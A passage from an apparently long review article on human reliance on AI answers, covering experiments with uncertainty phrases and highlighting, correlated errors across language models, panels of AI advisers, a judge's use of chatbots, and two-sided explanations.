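| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

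Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. A contradiction within one response resembles a conflict between two drafts, except that the reader has to notice it without a second text for comparison.

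The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Kim and colleagues did not vary the contradictions, so the three questions that had them may differ from the other nine in other ways that made people doubt the answers. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often one would lead people to reject a right answer. Seven in ten people still accepted the wrong answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that people are largely sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent, and less so to whether they are correct. People may therefore miss errors that a model makes consistently.

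### Marking the uncertainty in a single answer

An alternative is to show one answer with a signal of uncertainty. The user reads much less text than with several drafts and doesn't have to work out what differences in wording mean.

A phrase can signal uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of which were wrong, while a comparison group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI were 74.2% accurate, about the same as the best AI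 group.

The researchers attached the phrases expressing doubt at random, so an answer with one was no more likely to be wrong than an answer without one. The phrases still made people more accurate, probably because they raised people's estimate of the chance of error and prompted them to check. Participants who saw the first-person phrases reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the answers with a phrase and 23.0% of those without.

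A warning that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can lower people's overall accuracy when the AI is usually right. In the first-person group, people's accuracy when the AI was right was 92.2% without the phrase and 89.2% with it. When the AI was wrong, the phrase was associated with a rise in accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. At the experiment's error rate, the gain outweighs the loss. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would score 87.3% without the phrase and 85.5% with it. A phrase that appeared mainly on wrong answers would do better, but that would require a way to predict when the model is likely to be wrong. People were also less willing to use the system with the phrase (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without it), which gives companies a reason to leave such phrases out.

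Colour can mark the doubtful part of an answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. In the first experiment, on a question that the AI tended to get wrong, people with an AI search tool were right 47% of the time, compared with 93% for people with an ordinary search engine. The second experiment had 120 participants and used GPT-3, an older model. One version of the tool coloured a measurement red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. Another version also coloured the more probable measurements green. Accuracy on the hard question was 26% without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both.

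The highlighting worked because people asked again, and the conditions for doing so were unusually favourable. To create the hard question, Spatharioti and colleagues withheld the true measurements from the model on the first query and supplied them on any later one. A second query took seconds and was likely to return the right figures, so both the effort and the chance of success in the checking rule favoured asking again.

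Their first experiment also shows a limit of resampling. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so repeating a query would have returned the same text. Most people who pasted in the question got a wrong answer, while those who got a right one had tended to put the question in their own words. A tool that rewords the prompt before producing its second draft might therefore catch errors that repetition can't.

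Other experiments with highlighting are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), uncertainty highlighting was the only intervention that users rated significantly below the plain display in every category. The paper suggests that the highlighting may have discouraged people from following the model's advice in general instead of helping them choose when to follow it.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in showing a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers alone. The second group also saw a single uncertainty score, the third a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth a red tint on each uncertain word. None of these displays made people more accurate, with all four groups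 scoring between 61.7% and 65.7%.

The word-level tint raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people relied on the AI more without becoming more selective. The diagram left agreement unchanged, but people checked less, searching the web on 24.7% of questions instead of 34.2%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had already summarised the key information. People who saw the diagram or the single score were also less confident in their own answers. That could be an improvement if they had been overconfident before, but ratings on a five-point scale can't show whether they were.

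Highlighting doubled accuracy in one experiment and increased agreement with wrong answers in another. The car tool coloured only the measurements, which people needed for the decision, and the low-probability ones were often wrong. The medical display tinted words throughout the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident, and an answer with little red on it may look as though it has been checked.

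### Which approach works better?

No published experiment appears to compare several drafts directly with a single answer with its uncertainty marked, and the results above can't substitute for one. Participants in the Nobel experiment had no way to check the passages, so disagreement could only make them more hesitant. In the experiments with doubtful phrases and coloured measurements, people could look things up, and their doubt sometimes led them to the right answer. The difference in results may be due more to the chance to check than to the display.

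The two designs can also draw on the same evidence. If a number in a draft has a probability of 50% or less, the model would replace it at least half the time if it resampled from that point at temperature 1. Some software calculates uncertainty scores by generating several drafts that the user never sees and measuring how far they agree. Either way, an error that the model makes consistently can go undetected. Tan and colleagues found that a check based on the model's own probabilities also did much worse on self-consistent errors. Its score for the small Llama model fell from 82% to 63%.

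A fair comparison would hold that evidence constant. Researchers could generate ten drafts for each question, then show one group two conflicting drafts and another group a single draft with a note that four of the ten attempts gave a different answer. The conflicting drafts would give people a rival argument to examine, while the note would take only a few seconds to read. They would need to report results separately for errors that vary between drafts and errors that repeat across them, and run the test both with and without web access.

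Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing one passage for each of the two most common answers, along with the share of drafts that support each answer. If each draft had a 5% chance of being right and only one wrong answer were possible, the display would on average show 95% support for the wrong answer.

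## Answers from several models: agreement and dissent

When one model repeats an error in every draft, another company's model might answer differently. Products such as Microsoft's Council show the two models' answers side by side. If the answers match, the user has to decide how strong the agreement is as evidence, which depends on how often the models make the same error.

### What agreement is worth

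Take a yes-or-no question and three advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chances multiply:

All three right: 0.7³ = 0.343

All three wrong: 0.3³ = 0.027

They agree in 37% of cases, and they are right in 0.343 ÷ 0.37 = 93% of those. Now suppose that on half of the questions the three act as a single adviser, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, and that they are independent on the other half:

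All three right: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.5215

All three wrong: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635

The three advisers now agree in 68.5% of cases, but they are right in only 76% of those (0.5215 ÷ 0.685). If they always give the same answer, they are right 70% of the time, so the second and third advisers add nothing.

| Questions on which the three act as one | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree |
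|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 93% |
| Half | 68.5% | 76% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

Advisers that overlap more agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell which row of the table applies.

Dissent follows a simple rule when the advisers are independent and equally accurate. If each is right with probability *p*, the odds that the majority is right are

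(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) raised to the power (majority − minority)

Each dissenter cancels one member of the majority. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, the same as three advisers who all agree. A 3–2 or 2–1 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even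 when different companies had built them on different architectures.

The much lower overlap (9.6%) that Tan and colleagues found between a Qwen and a Llama model is compatible with this, because their figure covers every question that the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second got right. A second model often answers correctly where the first is wrong, but when both are wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, so the user sees them agree.

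The pattern persists in newer models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A few of the hardest questions referred to documents the models had not seen, but these were too few to explain the gap.

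Models may also make their shared errors consistently. In a small check of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found 15 that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as their separate answer patterns would predict. Each model usually gave the same wrong answer when sampled repeatedly, so resampling either one would rarely have exposed the error.

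How many independent opinions does a panel of models contain? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, answers this with a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

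All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. Individually, they were right on 64% to 72% of all the pairs, so unanimity was good evidence that an answer was correct. But it was much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent models, which would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these answers may be defensible readings rather than errors, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth and drew a third of the pairs from those that divided the annotators most.

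The overlap seems to be even greater for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Under Kohli's formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

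Even these correlations can understate the risk that every model fails at once, because each covers only two models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On problems like these, neither a person nor a program can get a correct answer by choosing among the models' answers.

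### Does it help to mix companies?

A designer might hope to reduce shared errors by pairing models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this can achieve less than expected. They consider two models that judge whether claims are true, and define false agreement as both accepting a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

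False agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using models that each accept 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

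Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Different-family pairs made less correlated errors than same-family pairs (0.26 against 0.36), but false agreement barely changed (8.9% against 9.8%). With a second way of reading the verdicts, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. In the worst case for the models' written answers, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. However, the test paired every true claim with a false one, and false claims are probably rarer in ordinary use.

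*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also reports the surprising result that errors from a Gemma model (Google) and a large Qwen model (Alibaba) were more alike than errors from two Qwen models of different sizes.

Measured diversity may be a better guide than the company's name when choosing models to compare. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models that score high on a statistical measure of diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though the gains were mostly small, such as 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9 on one general-knowledge test. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and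 got slightly fewer right. Leaving more questions unanswered helps little when a program must return an answer, but a person might prefer an open disagreement to a confident mistake.

Software can also detect some shared errors without being given the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in written answers, depending on the test. It can't catch the rest, because a model's answers are consistent when it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

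### How people respond to a panel

Tsuchiya and Baba studied how people respond to agreement among AIs in an experiment with 348 online workers. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each case, they gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

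Each adviser was a decision tree, not a language model. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of simple tests, such as whether the person is over 40. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction from the three features that had most influenced it. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). Participants also had to pick out the features that each AI had emphasised, so they probably read the advice more closely than chatbot users would.

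Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. In the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. Before seeing advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average, so the panels helped. But even with three advisers, the typical participant in the dating task would have scored higher by always following any single adviser.

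Whether the advisers agreed mattered more. With three advisers, either all agree or one dissents. The figures below treat the majority's answer as the AI's answer and cover only cases in which the participant initially disagreed with it.

| Task | RAIR, unanimous | RAIR, one dissenter | RSR, unanimous | RSR, one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
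| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

In the income task, people who began with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, but 60% of the time when one adviser dissented. However, people who began with the wrong answer were less likely to correct it when the panel was split. They switched to the right answer only 46% of the time, compared with 90% when the panel was unanimous.

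Dissent made participants less willing to follow the majority but no better at telling when they should. When the panel was unanimous, participants switched to right advice 90% of the time and to wrong advice 79% of the time. When the panel was split, the figures were 46% and 40%. Sensitivity (*d′*), estimated roughly from group averages, fell from about 0.5 to 0.15. In the other two tasks, participants gave in to a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

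In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, dissent occurred wherever the trees gave different answers and was not randomly assigned. The cases with dissent were probably harder. In the income task, participants were less confident about them even before seeing any advice (3.47 against 3.90 on a scale from 0 to 6). Part of the difference between unanimous and split panels may therefore come from the difficulty of the cases.

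Panels of five could also split 4–1 or 3–2. Participants' accuracy rose in all three tasks after a 4–1 split but did not change significantly in any after a 3–2 split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the 3–2 result to confusion and hesitation. Another possible reason is that, by the rule for independent advisers, a 3–2 majority is worth no more than one adviser, so even someone who weighed the answers perfectly would gain little. That can't be the whole explanation, because a 2–1 majority is worth the same and participants did gain from 2–1 majorities.

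Participants' confidence rose after advice in most conditions, whatever the size of the panel. It rose most when the advisers all agreed, from 3.90 to 4.41 in the income task with three advisers, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when one dissented. With a 3–2 split it fell further, from 3.79 to 3.17. It is sensible to become more confident after agreement and less so after disagreement, but the ratings can't show whether participants' confidence changed by the right amount.

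### Conformity, or just good sense?

Conformity is changing one's answer towards that of a majority. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people follow the group because it is probably right, from normative conformity, where they follow it to avoid standing out. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, which used an easy visual task, people went along with a plainly wrong group in 37% of trials.

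One of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants wrote that "the majority seemed more correct", and another that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". The statistical evidence for social pressure is weak. Tsuchiya and Baba calculated 18 correlations between how often people switched and how much pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AI was. Three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a chatty tone had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. If people switched because of social pressure, more human-like advisers should arguably have swayed them more.

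Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. Suppose a person is right 64% of the time, as these participants were, and consults three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The table covers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and assumes that the person's errors are independent of the panel's.

| | Independent advisers | Advisers who act as one on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous answers | 3,700 | 6,850 |
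| Right if the person always follows them | 3,430 | 5,215 |
| Right if the person ignores them | 2,368 | 4,384 |
| Wrong answers accepted by following | 270 | 1,635 |
| Of these, questions the person first got right | 173 | 1,046 |

Following the panel works better than ignoring it in both columns. But when the advisers overlap, a person who follows the panel accepts six times as many errors, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases gives up a right answer.

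These shared errors are also likely to do the most harm, because without disagreement to warn them, users see no reason to check. The office worker loses 60 minutes if an error gets through and would need 10 minutes to look up the answer. If the worker assumes that the advisers are independent, a unanimous answer has a 7% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of 4.4 minutes, so a check seems wasteful. If the advisers in fact behave like a single adviser on half the questions, the chance is 24% and the expected loss is 14.3 minutes, so the worker should check.

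People here misjudge how independent the advisers are, but deferring to them is not itself the mistake. An interface could correct that judgement by showing how often these models have been right when they agreed on similar questions. For Kohli's nine models, the label would read "right 91% of the time when unanimous", which is more useful than showing nine matching answers.

### A second opinion

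A panel of two has no majority when its members disagree. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on this case. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from a small text classifier that was right on 15 of them. They saw the AI's answer without first giving their own, so the experiments measure overreliance and underreliance but not RAIR or RSR.

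The first experiment had 428 participants. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw the judgement of a real crd-worker, chosen from people who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. The second opinions lowered overreliance by 0.26 standard deviations when they came from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, and by 0.44 when they came from those who agreed least. They also raised underreliance, by 0.14 standard deviations even with the workers who agreed most. Accuracy did not change significantly. Participants who saw second opinions took longer to decide and felt more confident in their correct decisions.

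Underreliance rose less than overreliance fell, but it applied to the 15 reviews the AI got right, while overreliance applied to only the five it got wrong. This helps to explain why accuracy stayed the same. Lu and colleagues point to the many second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. A worker who agreed with the AI on only 30% of the 20 reviews disagreed on 14. Since the AI made only five errors, at least nine of those objections were mistaken, and participants would have done better to ignore that worker.

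In the second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another AI model and others that it came from a person. People responded to disagreement in much the same way in both groups.

The third experiment, with 336 participants, let some people choose whether to ask for a second opinion. The researchers hoped they would ask mainly when the AI was wrong. Among everyone who had this option, overreliance again fell and underreliance again rose, but decisions did not take longer this time. People who asked at least once relied less on wrong answers than similar participants who had no second opinions, without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinion agreed with the AI fairly often. This comparison is weaker than the others because people who choose to ask may be more careful to begin with.

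Objections are more useful when they come from a source that is rarely wrong, and the second opinions in these experiments were often wrong. A strong second model would raise fewer false alarms than the crowd-workers did. If the trend Kim and colleagues found holds, it would also share more of the first model's errors, and so would more often fail to object when an objection was needed. None of these experiments tested people with two strong language models, so the net effect is unknown.

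### A judge looks for a "common core"

In 2024, a US federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, used agreement between models as evidence in a published opinion. In *U.S. v. Deleon*, a man had pointed a gun at a cashier, demanded money and left, all within about a minute. His sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom accepted that the court's earlier decisions settled the matter, but he wrote separately to argue that the court should reconsider them. To find the ordinary meaning of the phrase, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it ten times each.

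The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but Newsom judged that they "did coalesce, substantively, around a common core": physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or a device such as handcuffs. On that reading, pointing a gun would not count. He reasoned that consistent answers gave more confidence that a model had found the correct meaning.

There is a reasonable case for the method. Newsom had argued in an earlier opinion that language models learn from ordinary language, take account of context and are easy for anyone to consult. Asking three models ten times each is also much better than asking one model once, because it can reveal disagreement. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, criticise Newsom's reasoning but see some value in the exercise, because comparing varied answers can bring out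 aspects of a concept that a judge had not considered, even if the judge gives no weight to how often each answer appears.

Their main objection is that consistency, within a model or between models, does not establish that an answer is correct. The evidence on shared errors supports this objection. When three models have learned from much of the same text, their agreement on what a phrase means may add little to any one model's answer. Other scholars whom Nielsen and colleagues cite, including Brandon Waldon, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, doubt that a model's answers reveal how ordinary people use words at all. If they are right, consulting more models would not help.

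Newsom hoped that models would reduce judges' discretion in choosing between dictionary definitions, but a judge still has to read the 30 answers and decide what they have in common. When Nielsen and colleagues ran a similar query, the answers came to nearly 2,000 words. Newsom used one wording of the question, so the results don't show whether another wording would have produced a different common core. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, where they are least sure of their own view and the models may be more likely to fail.

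Newsom's earlier case shows how misleading one model's consistency can be. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. Newsom consulted ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and thought their answers suggested that it might. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues put the question ten times each to GPT-4 and to Gemini 1.5, Bard's successor. All ten of GPT-4's answers were "yes" or leaned that way, and all ten of Gemini's leaned towards "no". A judge who had sampled only one model would have found a common core, but its content would have depended on which model the judge used.

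## Arguments for and against an answer

Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times about the trampoline, and none of its answers leaned towards "no". A user can still get the case for "no" from the same model, because a language model will usually produce arguments for whichever side the prompt assigns. A two-sided explanation, which presents arguments for and against an answer, can therefore raise doubts about an error that the model repeats in every draft. It can also raise doubts about a right answer, because the model will produce arguments against that just as readily.

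### Two ways to show both sides

The simplest design asks the model two questions about one answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a claim and ten passages from Wikipedia. They asked it in one prompt why the claim was true and in another why it was false, and showed the replies side by side. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The supporting reply cited Voyager 2's visit in 1989 and Neptune's 14 known moons. The refuting reply cited proposals for future missions as proof of a second visit, and the same 14 moons as evidence against "more than 13".

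Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a bigger change, called evaluative AI, and explains it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision seems right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it, but never offers an answer. Most decision-support software resembles Bluster, while evaluative AI resembles Prudence.

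In Miller's mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the screen lists seven conditions and highlights the three most likely, without recommending any of them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding count in favour of that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can open another diagnosis to compare.

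Miller argues that people faced with something puzzling think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on the one that fits best. A recommendation instead leaves them to work out why the machine chose its answer, and it tends to fix their attention on that answer. The usual explanations don't help much, because they give reasons for the recommended answer and against the alternatives. In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it.

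Miller predicts from this that both overreliance and underreliance will fall, "because there is no recommendation to follow". That is partly true by definition, but people can still adopt whichever answer the evidence on screen favours, and that evidence comes from the same fallible model. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the design will probably take more effort to use. The design is meant for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

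### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si and colleagues tested the simpler design on 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other crowdworkers had written to fool people. The model was GPT-3.5, from 2023, which is far weaker than current models. When it gave a verdict with a one-sided explanation, the verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

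People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. One-sided explanations raised this to 74%, about the same as reading the ten passages (73%). The averages hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
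| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it got right. Since ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy with two-sided explanations works out at about 69%, which is lower than with one-sided explanations.

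A signal detection analysis suggests that adding the second argument made people's answers much less likely to match ChatGPT's verdicts, but hardly improved their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. With one-sided explanations, people sided with ChatGPT's verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, a sensitivity (*d′*) of 0.74. With two-sided explanations, which did not reveal the verdict, their answers matched it 73% and 44% of the time, a *d′* of 0.76. Reading the passages gave a *d′* of 0.91. These are rough estimates from small groups.

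By the same figures, switching from one-sided to two-sided explanations lowers people's accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT is right and raises it by 21 points when ChatGPT is wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the switch would improve overall accuracy only when ChatGPT was wrong more than 14 ÷ (14 + 21) = 40% of the time.

Two-sided explanations were no more helpful than the passages, because ChatGPT wrote both arguments from those same passages. The arguments added no evidence, and ChatGPT sometimes misreported the passages. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. The refuting argument correctly put Torre fifth, but the supporting argument cited Wikipedia as saying he was third. Readers who saw only the two arguments had no way to tell which one matched Wikipedia,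 and some chose the wrong one.

People who read the passages could compare a claim with its source, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for a one-sided explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less, and one participant trusted the AI less when its decision contradicted the evidence. But access to the evidence did not fully protect people from the AI's mistakes. When Si and colleagues showed the passages together with a one-sided explanation, people took slightly longer than with the passages alone, yet were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

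### Problems that users can't solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a harder situation, in which people could not look anything up and usually could not work out the answer. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

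Unlike in the fact-checking experiment, everyone in the five groups of 25 saw the AI's answer. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation, and a two-sided explanation.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided explanation was the only display that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure is false trust:

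False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

This differs from overreliance, which divides by all the wrong answers shown.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
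| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

These figures don't support the word "only". The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as wide with the reasoning trace as with the two-sided explanation, and accuracy was identical. Every display reduced false trust compared with the bare answer. The reasoning summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, an effect that Palod and colleagues credit to the two-sided explanation alone.

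The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides. Even this is tentative, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 11-point difference from one-sided explanations could easily be chance, and the three-point difference in false trust is negligible.

Both experiments found the same trade-off. Here, moving from one-sided to two-sided explanations lost 6.3 points when the AI was right and gained 11.1 when it was wrong, so it would produce a net gain only if the AI were wrong more than about 36% of the time. Palod and colleagues deliberately set the error rate at 50%, because a nearly perfect AI would make every display look good, but that rate favours the two-sided design.

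Prior knowledge may also matter. On problems that participants thought they could solve with more time, accuracy was 64.0% with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. On problems they said they already knew, it was 61.5% with both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone. The last group is small, but a list of objections might well lead a knowledgeable person to abandon a sound judgement.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether one-sided explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports, as Kim and colleagues did, that explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, with no gain in accuracy. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the US law school admission test, ordinary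 explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone to 72.5%. The AI on its own scored 60%. With these explanations, people answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, more than with any other display in the experiment.

The task may explain the difference. A law school admission question generally contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check an explanation against the text. Few high school graduates can check a page of calculus that way. If the task does explain the difference, the second argument matters most when readers can't test the first, which is also when they are least able to judge between the two.

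### When the system recommends nothing

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Miller's proposal on 302 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was a simple statistical classifier, and the researchers chose the houses so that it was wrong on half of them.

The evidence came from a formula that scores how strongly each feature of a house points to a given price:

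Weight of evidence = log [P(feature, given this price) ÷ P(feature, given any other price)]

A positive weight supports the price and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20% of the others. Being new then adds log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If 30% of high-priced houses lack a fireplace, compared with 60% of the others, lacking one adds log 0.5, or about −0.7. A new house without a fireplace has a total of 0.4, which is mild support. (These percentages are invented.)

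One group saw the AI's recommended price and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third saw the evidence about all three prices and no recommendation, as Miller suggests. For the two groups that saw no recommendation, overreliance means choosing the same wrong price as the AI.

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
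| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

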